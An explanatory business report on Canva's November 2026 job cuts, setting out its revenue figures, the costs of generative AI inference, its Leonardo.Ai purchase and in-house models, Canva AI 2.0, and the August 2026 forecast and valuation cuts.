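# Canva's November 2026 job cuts and its move to in-house generative AI

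## Canva's business before the restructure

Canva is a Sydney software company that sells online tools for making presentations, posters, social media graphics and other visual material. The tools suit people with no design training, who pick a template on the web or in a phone app and drag text and pictures into place. Melanie Perkins, Cliff Obrecht and Cameron Adams founded the company in 2013. By the end of 2025, about 265 million people were using Canva every month.

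On 4 November 2026 Canva announced a restructure affecting 1,271 people, or 22% of its workforce, according to Xinhua's *Australian design company Canva restructure to impact 22 pct of workforce* (2026). By then the company was well into a costly move towards generative AI, software that produces text, images, designs or code from a written request. It is unclear how far that move explains the job cuts, since Perkins's note to staff did not mention AI's impact. The answer depends on how Canva earned its money and how AI changed its costs.

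### What Canva sells and who pays for it

*Canva, the $26 billion design startup, launches a productivity suite* (Hinchliffe, 2022) traces Canva back to Fusion Books, a school yearbook publisher and the first company of Perkins and Obrecht, who later married. More than 100 investors turned Perkins down before Canva got started, according to *Canva's AI reckoning is forcing Melanie Perkins to rethink the company* (Hinchliffe, 2026). Adams, an interface designer at Google, joined as the third co-founder in 2012. Contrary Research puts the first funding round at US$1.6 million. Perkins is now chief executive, Obrecht chief operating officer and Adams chief product officer.

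Canva began as a tool for simple graphics and later expanded into office work. It added documents and websites in 2022, then spreadsheets and coding tools in April 2025, which put it in competition with Microsoft Office and Google Workspace. By September 2026 its users had made 4.5 billion presentations and 1.4 billion documents, according to company figures in *Canva’s productivity push is starting to gain traction* (Gordon, 2026).

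Canva offers a free basic version and charges a subscription for fuller ones. In 2022 it had 85 million users and 4 million paying customers, or about 5%. By the end of 2025 it had 265 million monthly users and 31.2 million paid users, or nearly 12%, according to *‘We’re Still Only 1 Percent of the Way There’*, Conrad's interview with Adams for Inc. The two ratios may not be strictly comparable, because one paying customer can be a firm with many users. Accounts of the latest year's growth differ. Entrepreneur India's *Gear Up For Canva AI 2.0* reports that paid users rose from 24 million to 31 million in the year to April 2026, while Capital Brief's *‘Biggest transformation yet’* gives a rise of 4 million and a total of over 250 million monthly users.

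Large employers were the last group of customers Canva pursued. Adams told Conrad that Canva noticed "pockets of people" already using the product inside big organisations, and built a version for their employers with controls over brand and shared material. That version went on sale in May 2024. By early 2026, business customers, which Canva counts as those with more than 25 seats, brought in over US$500 million a year, about an eighth of Canva's revenue. Free users matter to Canva because some become subscribers, and some subscribers bring in their employers.

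Canva had more than 230 million users who brought in no revenue directly, so its business worked only if they cost very little to serve. Its revenue of US$4 billion a year came to about US$15 per monthly user, or roughly US$128 per paying user.

### What the revenue figures measure

The US$4 billion is annualised revenue, which is what a company's subscriptions would bring in over twelve months if they continued at their current rate. For a growing company, this figure is higher than its revenue for the year just ended. For example, a company that takes in US$100 million in January and increases its monthly revenue by US$10 million every month would take in US$210 million in December. Its annualised revenue would then be US$2.52 billion, but its revenue for the year would be US$1.86 billion.

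Obrecht gave Mehta (2026) the figure of US$4 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025 for *Canva gets to $4B in revenue as LLM referral traffic rises*. The investor research site Sacra's *Canva* profile puts revenue for the 2025 calendar year at US$3.5 billion, citing Canva's own review of the year. That seems plausible, since Sacra estimates annualised revenue at US$2.8 billion a year earlier, and a steady rise from there to US$4 billion would average about US$3.4 billion.

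That figure is best treated as rough, though, and is probably slightly high. Canva was already giving US$3.5 billion as its annualised revenue in October 2025, so the number may later have been relabelled as full-year revenue. The quarterly sales also don't quite fit. The Next Web's *Canva’s backers cut $7.1bn from its valuation* (2026) puts revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at US$921.9 million, up 25.2%. If that is growth on the same quarter of 2025, revenue in the earlier quarter was about US$736 million. Provided sales never fell from one quarter to the next, revenue for 2025 was then at most about US$3.3 billion.

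Outsiders had little to check Canva's figures against, because it is a private company and was late in lodging the accounts that Australian law requires. *Canva Group pays $792,000 in infringement notices* (2026), a release from the corporate regulator ASIC, records that the 2024 accounts were due on 30 April 2025 and were lodged on 27 March 2026. Mediaweek found revenue of about US$2 billion and a net loss for 2024 in those accounts. Canva had announced annualised revenue of US$2.5 billion in October 2024. The two figures differ partly because they measure different things and partly because the accounts leave out some of the global business.

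Canva has long called itself profitable, meaning that its operations bring in more cash than they use. Accounting rules also count the shares it gives staff as an expense, although no cash leaves the company. Startup Daily's *‘Profitiness’* found that this expense was enough to turn 2022 into a loss equal to almost a quarter of revenue. Both descriptions are accurate, but the cash measure is more useful for a company facing a large new computing bill, because that bill must be paid in cash.

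### Generative models and what they cost

A generative model is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn a request into new text, pictures or code. To train one, engineers start with random numbers, run an enormous collection of examples through the model, and let a program adjust the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the output. Many image models learn to remove random noise that engineers have added to pictures. To make a new picture, such a model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, using the user's words as a guide at each one.

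Training is expensive, but the company pays for it only once for each version of the model. Inference, which means running the finished model, costs money with every request. Derek Hernandez, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, compared training to building a pickup truck and inference to paying for its petrol and mechanic's bills, in an interview for *AI was supposed to power Canva’s next act* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

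Once Canva had built its editor, each additional person using it to drag a photograph onto a template cost the company almost nothing. Software companies owe much of their profitability to this low cost of additional use. Hernandez called it their "secret sauce" and argued that AI is taking it away. When a free user asks for ten AI pictures, Canva has to pay for ten runs of a model and receives no payment from the user. Canva therefore limits how much AI people can use. In April 2026, it gave free users its basic AI and a small number of credits for the stronger models, and charged up to US$100 a month for nearly unlimited use.

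A software company can rent a generative model by sending each user's request to a supplier such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and paying by the amount of use. Renting requires no research team and gives immediate access to frontier models, the most capable and expensive general models on the market. But the bill grows with every request, and the supplier sets the price. Renting is also awkward for Canva because OpenAI, one of its partners, owns ChatGPT.

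The company can instead buy a firm that has already built a model, as Canva did in 2024 with Leonardo.Ai, a Sydney image-generation start-up. It then gets the researchers as well as the model. Or it can train a model from scratch, but it must pay for data, specialists and computing long before any customer benefits, and the result may be worse than a model it could have rented. Either way, the company still pays for the machines that run inference, but it no longer pays the supplier's margin, and it can build a small model that does one job cheaply.

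Whether it is worth owning a model depends mainly on volume. Suppose, for illustration, that a rented model costs 3 cents a picture, a company's own model costs 1 cent, and developing it costs US$20 million. The company saves 2 cents a picture, so it recovers its outlay after a billion pictures. Most firms never generate that many. According to Sacra, Canva's users were using its AI tools about 800 million times a month by the end of 2025. Not every use produces a picture, but Canva's volume is clearly on that scale.

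Obrecht said in April 2026 that with so many people using the service, "we have to own our models", along with the infrastructure that runs them. He told SaaStr, a publication for software companies, that Canva was already spending about 10% of its revenue on AI infrastructure and outside model providers. On revenue of US$4 billion a year, that would be about US$400 million. His solution was to use a frontier model only for requests that need one and handle the rest with smaller models on Canva's own servers or the user's device. His argument was about computing costs and did not involve payroll, though a company that trains its own models must pay for researchers and machines before it sees any savings.

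### Why chatbots threaten design software

Canva originally appealed to people who could not design because it made design easy. With a chatbot that makes pictures, the user does not need to design anything. Someone who wants a poster for a school fair can describe it in a sentence and get a finished image without using a template or an editor, and perhaps without opening Canva.

Some evidence suggests that this had begun to happen. According to The Information's *Canva Hits AI Speedbump on Costs, ChatGPT Competition*, Canva noticed more of its users turning to ChatGPT after OpenAI released an image model in April 2026 that was better at things like posters. The report relies on one unnamed person and gives no numbers, so the size of the shift is unknown. It is consistent with Hinchliffe's November 2026 description of a company under pressure from the cost of AI features and from users' ability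 to get their visuals elsewhere.

Adams's answer, as he told Gordon, is that users cannot simply "hit send" on an AI first draft; they need somewhere to move things around and change the words before colleagues see it. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is probably right about many customers. A company with fixed colours, fonts and logos, and several people who must approve a document, gets limited use from a flat picture it cannot easily alter. The argument is much weaker for someone making a school fair poster, who doesn't need Canva's editor if the first version is good enough.

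Chatbots also send Canva business. Canva has connected its service to ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, so people can reach it from inside a conversation, and Conrad reported that it was among the ten sites to which such assistants refer the most users. But this leaves Canva dependent on companies that can now do part of its job themselves. It could most easily lose users with small, occasional tasks. Few of them probably pay, so losing them would barely reduce revenue at first. The effect would come later, because subscribers and business accounts have tended to start out as casual users.

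### Canva's confidence in April 2026

Shares in other design companies had already fallen by mid-April 2026. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, was down more than 30% in twelve months, and Figma, which makes software that product teams use to design apps and websites, was down almost 85% since its stock market listing. Gordon (2026), in *Canva debuts a new suite of agentic tools*, attributed these falls to a general fear that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would take over the work of companies that sell software by subscription.

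Obrecht told Gordon that Canva had "fortunately avoided being hit by that SaaS apocalypse" and that its shares were still changing hands at a valuation of US$42 billion, the level of an employee share sale in August 2025. SaaS, short for software as a service, is software that customers use online and pay for by subscription. He was speaking at the launch of Canva AI 2.0, a rebuilt version of the product in which users describe what they want in conversation. Clune, in *Canva’s head of design departs a week after Canva AI 2.0 release*, quoted him describing the launch as a change from "a design platform with AI tools" to "an AI platform with design tools". But he acknowledged that Canva would have to disrupt itself or be disrupted by others.

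The comparison with Adobe and Figma flattered Canva because their shares trade publicly and fall in price when investors sell. Canva's US$42 billion valuation came from a private sale whose terms the company controlled, so it could stay the same while opinions of the company changed. This had happened before. Investors valued Canva at US$40 billion in 2021 and cut that to US$26 billion in 2022, saying they wanted to bring it closer to public markets. In April, Obrecht could fairly claim only that nobody had yet marked down the US$42 billion valuation. Canva's growth supported him better, with annualised revenue up by more than 40% in 2025.

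In August 2026 Canva cut its forecast for the year's revenue growth from 30% to 20%. Within two weeks Blackbird and Airtree, two of its long-standing investors, had lowered their valuation of the company to US$34.9 billion. Canva's internal valuation, which sets the price at which employees can sell their shares, was then US$31 billion.

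## Leonardo.Ai and the Canva Design Model, 2024 to April 2026

Canva's first generative AI features ran on other companies' models. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out, it launched Magic Write, a writing tool that used OpenAI's technology. Canva's early image generator used Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable model from the London company Stability AI, according to Boorghani's *Canva has a shiny new text-to-image generator*. Canva got its own general image model in 2024 by buying Leonardo.Ai, which had just built one.

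### Buying Leonardo.Ai

Canva announced the purchase of Leonardo.Ai on 29 July 2024. JJ Fiasson, Jachin Bhasme and Chris Gillis had founded the Sydney start-up in late 2022, and 19 million people had since registered to use its image generator. Canva said in its announcement that those users had generated more than a billion images in 18 months.

Leonardo had also started out on Stable Diffusion (Goldman, 2024, *Canva plans to acquire an AI startup criticized for generating deepfake porn*). It added controls that professional users wanted, such as the ability to train a small model on a set of photographs so that the same character appeared in every new picture. Leonardo released Phoenix, its own image model, in June 2024. Canva praised Phoenix for following prompts closely and rendering legible text. Image models of the time often garbled text, which made them a poor fit for a company whose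 customers make posters and slides.

Neither company published the sale price. Startup Daily's *The price of AI* estimated it from documents of Blackbird, an investor in both companies. Blackbird valued its Leonardo stake at A$29.7 million in June 2024, from which the Australian Financial Review inferred a value of about A$320 million for the whole company. Earlier press reports had said Blackbird held 20%, which would imply less than half that value. But a Blackbird spokesperson said the sale price was higher than A$320 million, so that figure is probably a minimum. Leonardo had been worth about A$121 million in December 2023.

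Canva paid for much of the deal in shares, which went to Leonardo's investors and founders, though the founders also took some cash. It could not pay for computing in shares. Leonardo had been talking to venture capital firms about another funding round when Canva bought it, and Capital Brief's *Leonardo.Ai begins a second life under Canva* describes access to Canva's costly AI chips as one of the main things Leonardo gained. Fiasson said more chips let researchers run more experiments at the same time.

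Canva also took on Leonardo's legal and reputational problems. In March 2024 the news site 404 Media had reported that Leonardo did too little to stop people making fake pornography of real people. Adams told Goldman that the company had since done "a ton of work" to tighten its systems. He said Leonardo had trained Phoenix on "publicly available" data and openly licensed material, but Goldman noted that there was no proof this excluded copyrighted work copied from the web. Canva already promised to cover its large business customers if someone sued them over AI output. It might have passed some of that risk back to the supplier of a rented model, but Phoenix had no outside supplier.

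### Dream Lab and the models Canva still rented

In October 2024, two months after completing the purchase, Canva launched Dream Lab, an image generator that ran on Phoenix. Users typed a description, chose from 15 styles such as 3D render or illustration, and could add a reference picture to guide the result. TechRadar's *Canva unveils new image generator powered by Leonardo.ai* (2024) adds that Dream Lab could handle scenes with several subjects. Leonardo continued as a separate service, although Canva reorganised it in 2026.

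After launching Dream Lab, Canva continued to use models from OpenAI, Google and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models. The older Stable Diffusion generator was still available when Dream Lab launched, as were several image apps from other companies. Canva was on good enough terms with OpenAI in April 2025 for Adams to give an interview, *Canva enables creativity with AI* (2025), for OpenAI's website.

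Stef Corazza, Canva's head of AI research, explained when the company trains its own models in TechRadar's *Why doesn't Canva just use GPT, Claude, Gemini...?*. When Canva adds an AI feature, it uses an outside model if a good one exists and waits to see whether people want the feature. If millions do, Canva trains a smaller model for that one job, helped by records of what users asked for, how they edited the results and what they published. If the feature fails, Canva has lost some fees for the outside model but has not wasted months of research.

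This is a sensible way to avoid building things nobody wants, but Canva's bill for outside models should rise fastest just after it launches something popular. Suppose a feature uses a rented model at 3 cents a picture and grows from 1 million pictures a month to 50 million. The monthly bill rises from US$30,000 to US$1.5 million. If Canva then needs six months to train a replacement, it pays another US$9 million before it saves anything.

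### What the Canva Design Model produces

Canva launched the Canva Design Model on 30 October 2025. It turns a written request into a design that opens in Canva's editor with its parts still separate, whereas the image models Phoenix and Lucid Origin produce a picture. The Letter Two's *Canva’s New Design Model and AI Assistant* traces Lucid Origin to the Leonardo purchase.

A picture file is a grid of coloured dots, or pixels. An A4 poster at normal print quality has about 8.7 million of them. If the poster advertises a school fair on 14 June, the date is just a patch of dark pixels, and the file has no record that they spell anything. If the school moves the fair to 21 June, someone can paint over the old date and try to match the lettering, or use an image model to generate a new version. That requires another run of the model, and the new version may have the right date but a different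 tent or a slightly different shade of blue.

In a layered design, the file is a list of objects. The background is one object, the title is another, and the date is a text box with its own wording, font, size, colour and position. To change the date, the user clicks on the box and types "21 June". Nothing else on the poster moves, and Canva does not have to run a model. Editable designs are therefore convenient and also help lower AI costs, because small corrections made by hand cost almost nothing.

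To produce the poster, the user types a request in the editor and presses a "generate design" button. Adams told The Rundown AI in April 2026 that language-model software interprets the request and Canva's design training guides the layout. The system then creates new text, pictures and shapes and arranges them on the page. Adams said it does not reassemble existing templates. The design opens in the ordinary editor, where colleagues can change it like any other Canva file.

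The Design Model's most distinctive feature is its training data. Image models usually learn from finished pictures with captions. Adams said that Canva trained the Design Model on millions of designs in structured form, along with the sequence of edits people made to produce them. These edits record steps that a finished design doesn't show, such as someone moving the date on a poster from the bottom to under the title and making it larger. Canva's researchers also deliberately added flaws to good designs, such as bad spacing, so that the model would learn to detect and score such errors.

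OpenAI and Google can collect vast numbers of finished posters from the web, but not Canva's edit histories. This gives Canva a better reason to build a design model than another general image model, where it has no such advantage. It does need designers' cooperation, and in 2023 it set up a US$200 million fund that pays royalties to designers who agree to let Canva train AI on their work.

Danny Wu, Canva's head of AI products, told The Letter Two that the Design Model was medium-sized, much smaller than the largest language models, but Canva gave no exact size or test results. The company also called it the world's first design foundation model, according to PetaPixel's *Canva’s New ‘Creative OS’ Promises to Be Its Biggest Evolution Yet* (2025). A foundation model is a large model that can serve as the base for many features. Users can check that the text boxes are editable, but without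 test results, outsiders cannot tell how often the first layout is good enough to use.

Layers do not solve every editing problem either. A photograph inside a layered poster is still a grid of pixels, so changing the expression on someone's face takes another AI request. In March 2026, Canva made flat pictures easier to edit with Magic Layers, which splits them into movable objects and live text. Martechvibe's *Canva Introduces Magic Layers, Turning Static AI Outputs into Editable Designs* says users can upload an image and get back an editable version with the same layout. Someone who made the school fair poster in ChatGPT could therefore bring it to Canva just to change the date. Canva would still be useful after a chatbot had made the first draft, though its role would be smaller than making the whole poster.

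### Canva AI 2.0

Canva announced Canva AI 2.0 on 16 April 2026, at its annual event in Los Angeles, after a two-year rebuild. Earlier versions put AI tools alongside the normal menus. In version 2.0, the user describes a goal by typing or speaking, receives an editable design, and asks for changes in the same conversation. The Design Model keeps the objects in a design separate, so a request to change a headline should not alter the pictures.

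The larger technical change was in how the software chooses its tools. Capital Brief reported that Canva's engineers turned every existing feature into a function that an AI system can call. The announcement, carried in Agile Brand Guide's *Canva Unveils Canva AI 2.0, Reimagining How The World Designs and Works*, gave the example of a user who asks in one sentence for a campaign to launch a range of summer products. The system then selects and runs the tools needed to make each piece. Software that carries out a task in several steps like this is called agentic.

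Canva AI 2.0 also keeps a profile of each user's preferences and past designs, and applies their usual fonts and colours to new work. Connectors let it draw on material in Slack, Notion, Zoom, Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar, so it can turn a Zoom meeting transcript into a summary document. It can do research on the web and fill in spreadsheets. Users can schedule jobs, such as a batch of social media posts every Friday, to run while they are offline.

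These features probably made each user more expensive to serve. In the old editor, a person who wanted a chart clicked on the chart tool, but in a conversation Canva has to run a model just to work out that the person wants one. A campaign may need many runs. Scheduled jobs use computing power even when the user is away, and some of their output may never be read.

Canva relied on its credit limits and on price tiers of up to US$100 a month to contain that cost. Obrecht described the top tier to Gordon as "almost all-you-can-eat", although it limited use of the most powerful models. A customer on that tier would pay US$1,200 a year, more than nine times the roughly US$128 Canva earned from its average paying user. The tier suits people who use AI heavily at work, but it could not cover the cost of a much larger number of light users who pay little or nothing.

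Canva started with a research preview for the first million people who found the feature on its home page, less than 0.4% of its monthly users. Fortune (2026) reported that Canva later slowed the wider rollout because of the cost.

### The research group

Canva's models come from a group called Canva Original Research and Exploration (CORE). According to the April announcement, CORE had more than 100 researchers. Capital Brief reported more than 120 people and said the group had grown out of Canva's purchase of Leonardo. Either figure is about 2% of Canva's workforce of some 6,000.

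It is unclear how much the group had grown. Leonardo alone had about 120 researchers, engineers and designers when Canva bought it. The counts may cover different jobs, and some of Leonardo's people stayed with its separate product, so Canva could still have hired many people. Adams said in mid-2026 that the team had grown over the previous year. Canva was still recruiting that July. One of its advertisements, *Research Scientist* (2026), was for a post in Beijing working on efficient AI, which aims to get the same results from less computing.

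Canva said its first generation of models took more than two years to develop and that it could now train, test and release a new one in as little as a month. The improvement is probably real, but the comparison overstates it. The first two years presumably included hiring and setting up computing systems, and a month is the best case. Updating an existing model is also easier than creating one.

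The company also added to its AI staff by buying other firms. About a week before the launch, it acquired Simtheory, which makes a platform for building AI agents, and Ortto, which makes marketing software.

### "Seven times faster and 30 times cheaper"

At the launch, Canva claimed that its AI was seven times faster and 30 times cheaper than "comparable" frontier models. Gordon and Quartz (2026) both reported this as a description of Canva's AI in general. The announcement actually said "up to", and the two numbers came from different models:

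| Canva model | What it does | Claimed speed | Claimed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteus | Applies the style of one image to another | 2 times faster | 23 times cheaper |
| Lucid Origin | Makes images from text | 5 times faster | 30 times cheaper |
| I2V | Turns an image into video | 7 times faster | 17 times cheaper |

None of the three models was both seven times faster and 30 times cheaper. Obrecht said in Infinity Compliance's *Canva’s Cameron Adams* that Canva's models cost between five and 30 times less to run than frontier models. The three published savings were all at least 17-fold, so he was presumably including other models with smaller savings.

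Canva did not name the rival models or explain how it ran the comparison. It published no measure of quality alongside the figures, and a small model can easily be cheaper than a large one if its pictures are worse. It also did not say whether it had compared its own running costs with suppliers' prices, which include a profit margin and some contribution to research that Canva's running costs would not.

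Even if the figures are right, they overstate the financial benefit. In the earlier example, a rented model costs 3 cents a picture. A model that is three times cheaper costs 1 cent and saves 2 cents, while one that is 30 times cheaper costs a tenth of a cent and saves 2.9 cents, only 45% more. If development costs US$20 million, Canva needs to make about 690 million pictures to recover the money with the model that is 30 times cheaper, compared with a billion with the other.

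The savings also apply only to the work that these models do. Suppose Canva spends US$100 on outside models, including US$40 on images. Switching to an image model that is 30 times cheaper would reduce the total to about US$61. In a conversational product, much of the other US$60 may go on language models that interpret requests and choose tools. Canva published no comparison for that kind of work, or for the Design Model. Its claim is good evidence that it had found cheaper ways to make images and video, but a poor guide to how its total AI bill would change.

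### "An AI company"

In July 2026 news outlets reported that Adams now considered Canva an AI company. The News International's *We're now an AI company, not a design one, says Canva cofounder* (2026) took the statement from an interview recorded at the Cannes Lions advertising festival. In the transcript, Masters of Scale's *The quiet reinvention of a $42b business*, it was the host, Bob Safian, who said that, by Adams's own account, Canva was now "an AI company that does design". Adams did not object, and replied that it had been "a big change".

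Adams supported the description by pointing to Canva's researchers and to technology that did more than repackage a language model. That was fair, since few design companies had trained a model on the way people edit. But when Safian asked whether he had a favourite among the big AI models, Adams said Canva was "pretty model agnostic" and welcomed the competition between Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. An AI company in his sense could still get much of its AI from other companies. Canva's customers may not mind, since Adams had told The Rundown AI that most people do not care which model they are using. If so, owning models helps Canva mainly by lowering its costs and improving its product, and calling itself an AI company is unlikely to win it many subscribers.

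Adams also said AI was changing work inside Canva. Small teams now released improvements every week, he said, whereas the company had once tried to move 6,000 people "like the Titanic". Staff had recently spent a week trying out AI tools instead of doing their normal work, and almost half of the 400 to 500 projects they produced were now more or less in regular use. He said a trademark-checking tool had saved the legal team 1,500 hours, a little less than one person's full-time work for a year.

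## The AI bill and the August 2026 forecast cut

Canva expected Canva AI 2.0 to bring in more paying subscribers. The product was popular with users, but it cost so much to run that Canva slowed the rollout. On 3 August 2026 the Australian Financial Review reported that Canva had suffered an "AI bill shock" and had cut its forecast for the year's revenue growth from 30% to 20%. According to The Next Web, the newspaper blamed the soaring cost of frontier models.

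### Why AI 2.0 cost so much

Canva had its own models in April 2026, but it launched AI 2.0 on other companies' frontier models. Obrecht later described those frontier models as "amazing at what they do" but very expensive. Overnight Success, a publication for start-up founders, reported his remarks, which he made on stage with John Collison, co-founder of payments company Stripe.

A single request to AI 2.0 can lead to many paid steps. In Obrecht's example, the software researches a subject on the web, looks up the customer's brand, makes a campaign of designs and images, and later measures how well the campaign did. At every step a model reads and writes tokens, the small pieces of text or image data by which suppliers usually charge. The model may also have to reread its earlier work before each new step. If each of ten steps adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads everything so far, it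 reads 55,000 tokens in total, compared with 10,000 for ten separate questions of the same size. Suppliers often discount repeated text, but the cost of a long task can still grow much faster than its number of steps.

Use of Canva's AI was already rising quickly before the launch. According to Quartz, Danny Wu told Bloomberg that the platform had handled more than 50 trillion tokens in the past year, including more than 10 trillion in March. By those rounded figures, March's use was nearly three times the average for the other eleven months. People with access to AI 2.0 then began making three times as many designs as users of the previous version had.

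Perkins told Osmonbekov that demand had "significantly exceeded" Canva's expectations. She also said that the average AI task cost too much and that Canva had been "relying too heavily on frontier models", according to Novaknown's *Canva Hits 1,271 Jobs After Its Users Drifted to ChatGPT* (2026). Song (2026), writing for the Korean site Wikitree, dates both remarks to early August.

Canva gave the preview to the first million people who found it on the home page. People who go looking for a new AI feature are probably keener than average, so Canva perhaps should have expected them to be expensive. Their use was a poor guide to what the other 264 million users would do, but Canva still had to pay for it.

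### How the bill fits the April claim

At the same launch, Canva had advertised in-house models up to 30 times cheaper than frontier models. That claim covered images and video but not the language models that an agentic product uses constantly, so Canva could still have run up a large bill even if the claim was true.

But this does not explain everything. Bratton (2026) reported in *Figma, Canva Showing Growing Pains of AI Pivot*, a newsletter from The Information, that Canva's in-house image and video models were not ready in time for the rollout. That is hard to reconcile with an April announcement that gave a speed and a relative cost for each. Perhaps the models worked in other parts of Canva and the engineers had not yet connected them to AI 2.0, or perhaps their results were not good enough for it. In either case, much of the bill came from models Canva rented rather than from the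 in-house models described in April.

Canva's habit of starting new features on outside models, which Corazza had described to TechRadar, also made the problem likely. This approach works well when use of a feature starts small and grows slowly. But people used AI 2.0 heavily from the start, so Canva had little time to train replacements while the bill was still low.

Obrecht told Collison that Canva wanted quality, low cost and low latency (the delay before a user gets an answer). He thought a company could buy quality from an outside supplier but would lose on cost and latency. Canva therefore brought image and design generation in-house, since it considers them central to what customers want. Canva Craft, which it released in October, was partly a response to its AI bill. By September Adams was also making the argument to other companies. In John (2026), *Why Canva hit the brakes on its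 huge AI rollout*, he explained why brands should look beyond the hype around the biggest AI models.

### How much a cheaper model saves

As an illustration, suppose that every AI task costs the same on a frontier model, and that Canva moves a share *s* of its tasks to an in-house model that costs a thirtieth as much per task. The average cost per task then falls to (1 − *s*) + *s*/30 of its old level, which is 52% if Canva moves half its tasks and 13% if it moves 90% of them.

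The second column of results below repeats the calculation for a model five times cheaper, the low end of the range Obrecht gave in April.

| Share of tasks moved | Average cost, model 30 times cheaper | Average cost, model 5 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 52% | 60% |
| 75% | 28% | 40% |
| 90% | 13% | 28% |
| All | 3% | 20% |

When Canva has moved half its tasks in-house, the tasks still on frontier models account for 50 of the remaining 52 percentage points of its original bill, so an even cheaper in-house model could save at most two more points. To save much more, Canva has to move more tasks, and the last ones to move will probably be the hard ones, for which it most needs a frontier model.

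By 12 August Perkins had told Osmonbekov that Canva had cut its cost per task by nearly 90% since April. To get a 90% fall from in-house models alone, Canva would have had to move about 93% of its tasks to a model 30 times cheaper. A model five times cheaper would have cut costs by at most 80%, even if it handled every task. Moving 93% of tasks in four months would be a lot of work, even for a company with more than 100 AI researchers. Perkins said Canva had also rebuilt the product's architecture, so some of the saving probably came from completing each task with fewer or shorter model runs. Cheaper outside models may also have helped.

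The 90% saving is per task and compares August with the April launch, when costs were unusually high, so a task could still cost more than one in Canva's older and simpler AI tools. The total bill would not necessarily be 90% lower either, because ten times as many equally heavy users would bring it back to its old level. If all 265 million monthly users used the product as heavily as the million people Canva started with, the bill would be about 26 times what that first million cost at April's prices. Most people would use AI 2.0 much less than that, but the saving clearly did not make a full rollout cheap.

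### The cost of free users

Most of those 265 million people pay nothing. Bratton reported that Obrecht told The Information the cost of serving them had been "very low" before AI and then became much higher. Obrecht told Collison that the cost per user had risen from cents per month to "many, many more cents per month".

Spending one extra cent a month on AI for each of Canva's roughly 234 million free users would cost about US$28 million a year. Ten extra cents a month would cost about US$280 million, or 7% of Canva's annualised revenue. Canva has seven or eight free users for every paying one, so covering that increase would take about US$9 of the US$128 it earns from an average paying user in a year. Canva would still have to pay for the subscriber's own AI use out of the rest.

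Obrecht had anticipated this in April, when he told Gordon that a company can pay for its users with venture capital for only so long. The same article cited an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that ranked Canva as the third most used generative AI product on the web, just behind Google's Gemini. Google can pay for Gemini's free users out of its advertising profits, while Canva has to rely mostly on subscriptions.

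Canva kept its credit limits rather than cutting off AI for free users, which would save the most money but lose some future subscribers to free chatbots. Novaknown, citing The Information, reported that Canva was moving towards charging by the amount of AI people use. Heavy users would then at least pay for their own computing.

Canva does not have much freedom to raise prices, though. On 1 September Google added Pics, an image generator and editor that also works inside its documents and slides, to existing subscriptions to its AI Pro plan and several of its business plans. State of AI's *AI Cost Canva $7 Billion and Its 2026 Listing* (2026) points out that Google owns both the model behind Pics and the chips that run it, so it pays no outside supplier when someone makes a picture.

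### From a high bill to slower growth

A high AI bill directly reduces profit, not revenue, but Canva's revenue forecast fell because the company responded to the bill by offering AI 2.0 to fewer people. Canva had expected the rollout to bring in paying subscribers, so a smaller rollout meant fewer subscriptions. Perkins told Osmonbekov that Canva preferred to slow down and fix the costs before offering the product widely.

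Figma ran into the same problem that month, but it gave customers free use of AI tools that were still in testing and paid for the inference itself. Its revenue grew 48% in the second quarter, but its free-cash-flow margin, the share of revenue left in cash after running costs and investment, fell from 27% to 14% in a single quarter. Its shares dropped about 15% after the results. Canva gave up some growth to avoid a similar fall in its margin. Hernandez thought Canva was protecting its profitability ahead of a possible stock market listing. Perkins was talking about computing costs, not payroll, but a company willing to give up growth for profit has a reason to look at its other costs too.

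If Canva's 2025 revenue was US$3.5 billion, 30% growth would have brought its 2026 revenue to US$4.55 billion, and 20% growth would bring it to US$4.2 billion, which is US$350 million less. If 2025 revenue was US$3.3 billion, which fits the quarterly figures better, the difference is US$330 million.

Canva's revenue kept growing, but more slowly. Even the lower forecast was US$700 million above its 2025 revenue, and second-quarter revenue rose 25.2%, though this missed the company's internal target. Canva had expected some slowdown from the start, since its initial forecast of 30% growth was well below the rise of more than 40% in annualised revenue during 2025. *‘The hardest moment in our thirteen-year history’: Canva cuts jobs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Perkins later told staff growth had slowed for the first time in a decade.

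The new forecast implied a weak second half. If revenue grew about 25% in each of the first two quarters, growth would have to fall to about 16% in the second half for full-year 2026 growth to be 20%.

A comparison with the previous year can also hide a more recent stall. Canva's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 annualises to about US$3.7 billion, less than the US$4 billion it announced for the end of 2025. The two figures may not count quite the same things, so this does not prove that revenue had fallen since December, but it suggests that Canva grew very little in the first half of 2026. Novaknown, using Australian Financial Review data, reported in November that annualised revenue had been flat all year.

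If growth stalled that early, the slowed rollout probably explains only part of the forecast cut. AI 2.0 came out in mid-April, and Canva missed its target for the quarter that ended less than eleven weeks later.

The size of the gap also suggests this. At US$128 a year each, about 2.7 million paying users would bring in US$350 million. But people who subscribed at a steady rate between the launch and the end of December would have paid for only about four months of 2026 on average, so Canva would have needed nearly 8 million of them, on top of the subscribers it was going to gain anyway. By the highest count, it had added 7 million in the year before the launch. About 800,000 new customers paying US$100 a month would have been enough, and Canva may have hoped for some of those, but that is still a lot to expect from one product in its first months.

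Competition is the obvious candidate for explaining the rest of the missing growth. State of AI claims that lost market share had nothing to do with the forecast cut, but The Information reported in August that Canva's executives had noticed users turning to ChatGPT. Perkins's explanation was also more flattering to Canva, since it blamed too much demand rather than too little. The AI bill was certainly real, because Canva would hardly have held back its biggest launch without a strong reason. But the bill doesn't seem to have been large enough, or to have come early enough, to explain the whole shortfall.

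### The valuation cuts

On 14 August the Australian Financial Review reported that two of Canva's oldest backers had lowered their valuations of the company, and that Canva's own internal valuation had also fallen. Some published accounts give a drop from US$42 billion to US$35 billion, and others from US$38.9 billion to US$31 billion. Both are correct, and they differ because they come from different valuers.

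| Valuation | Before | Reported in August 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbird and Airtree | US$42 billion | US$34.9 billion | 17% |
| Canva's own independent valuation | US$38.9 billion | US$31 billion | 20% |

The US$35 billion in some reports is US$34.9 billion rounded up. Australian headlines often gave the backers' cut as A$10 billion, which is equal to US$7.1 billion.

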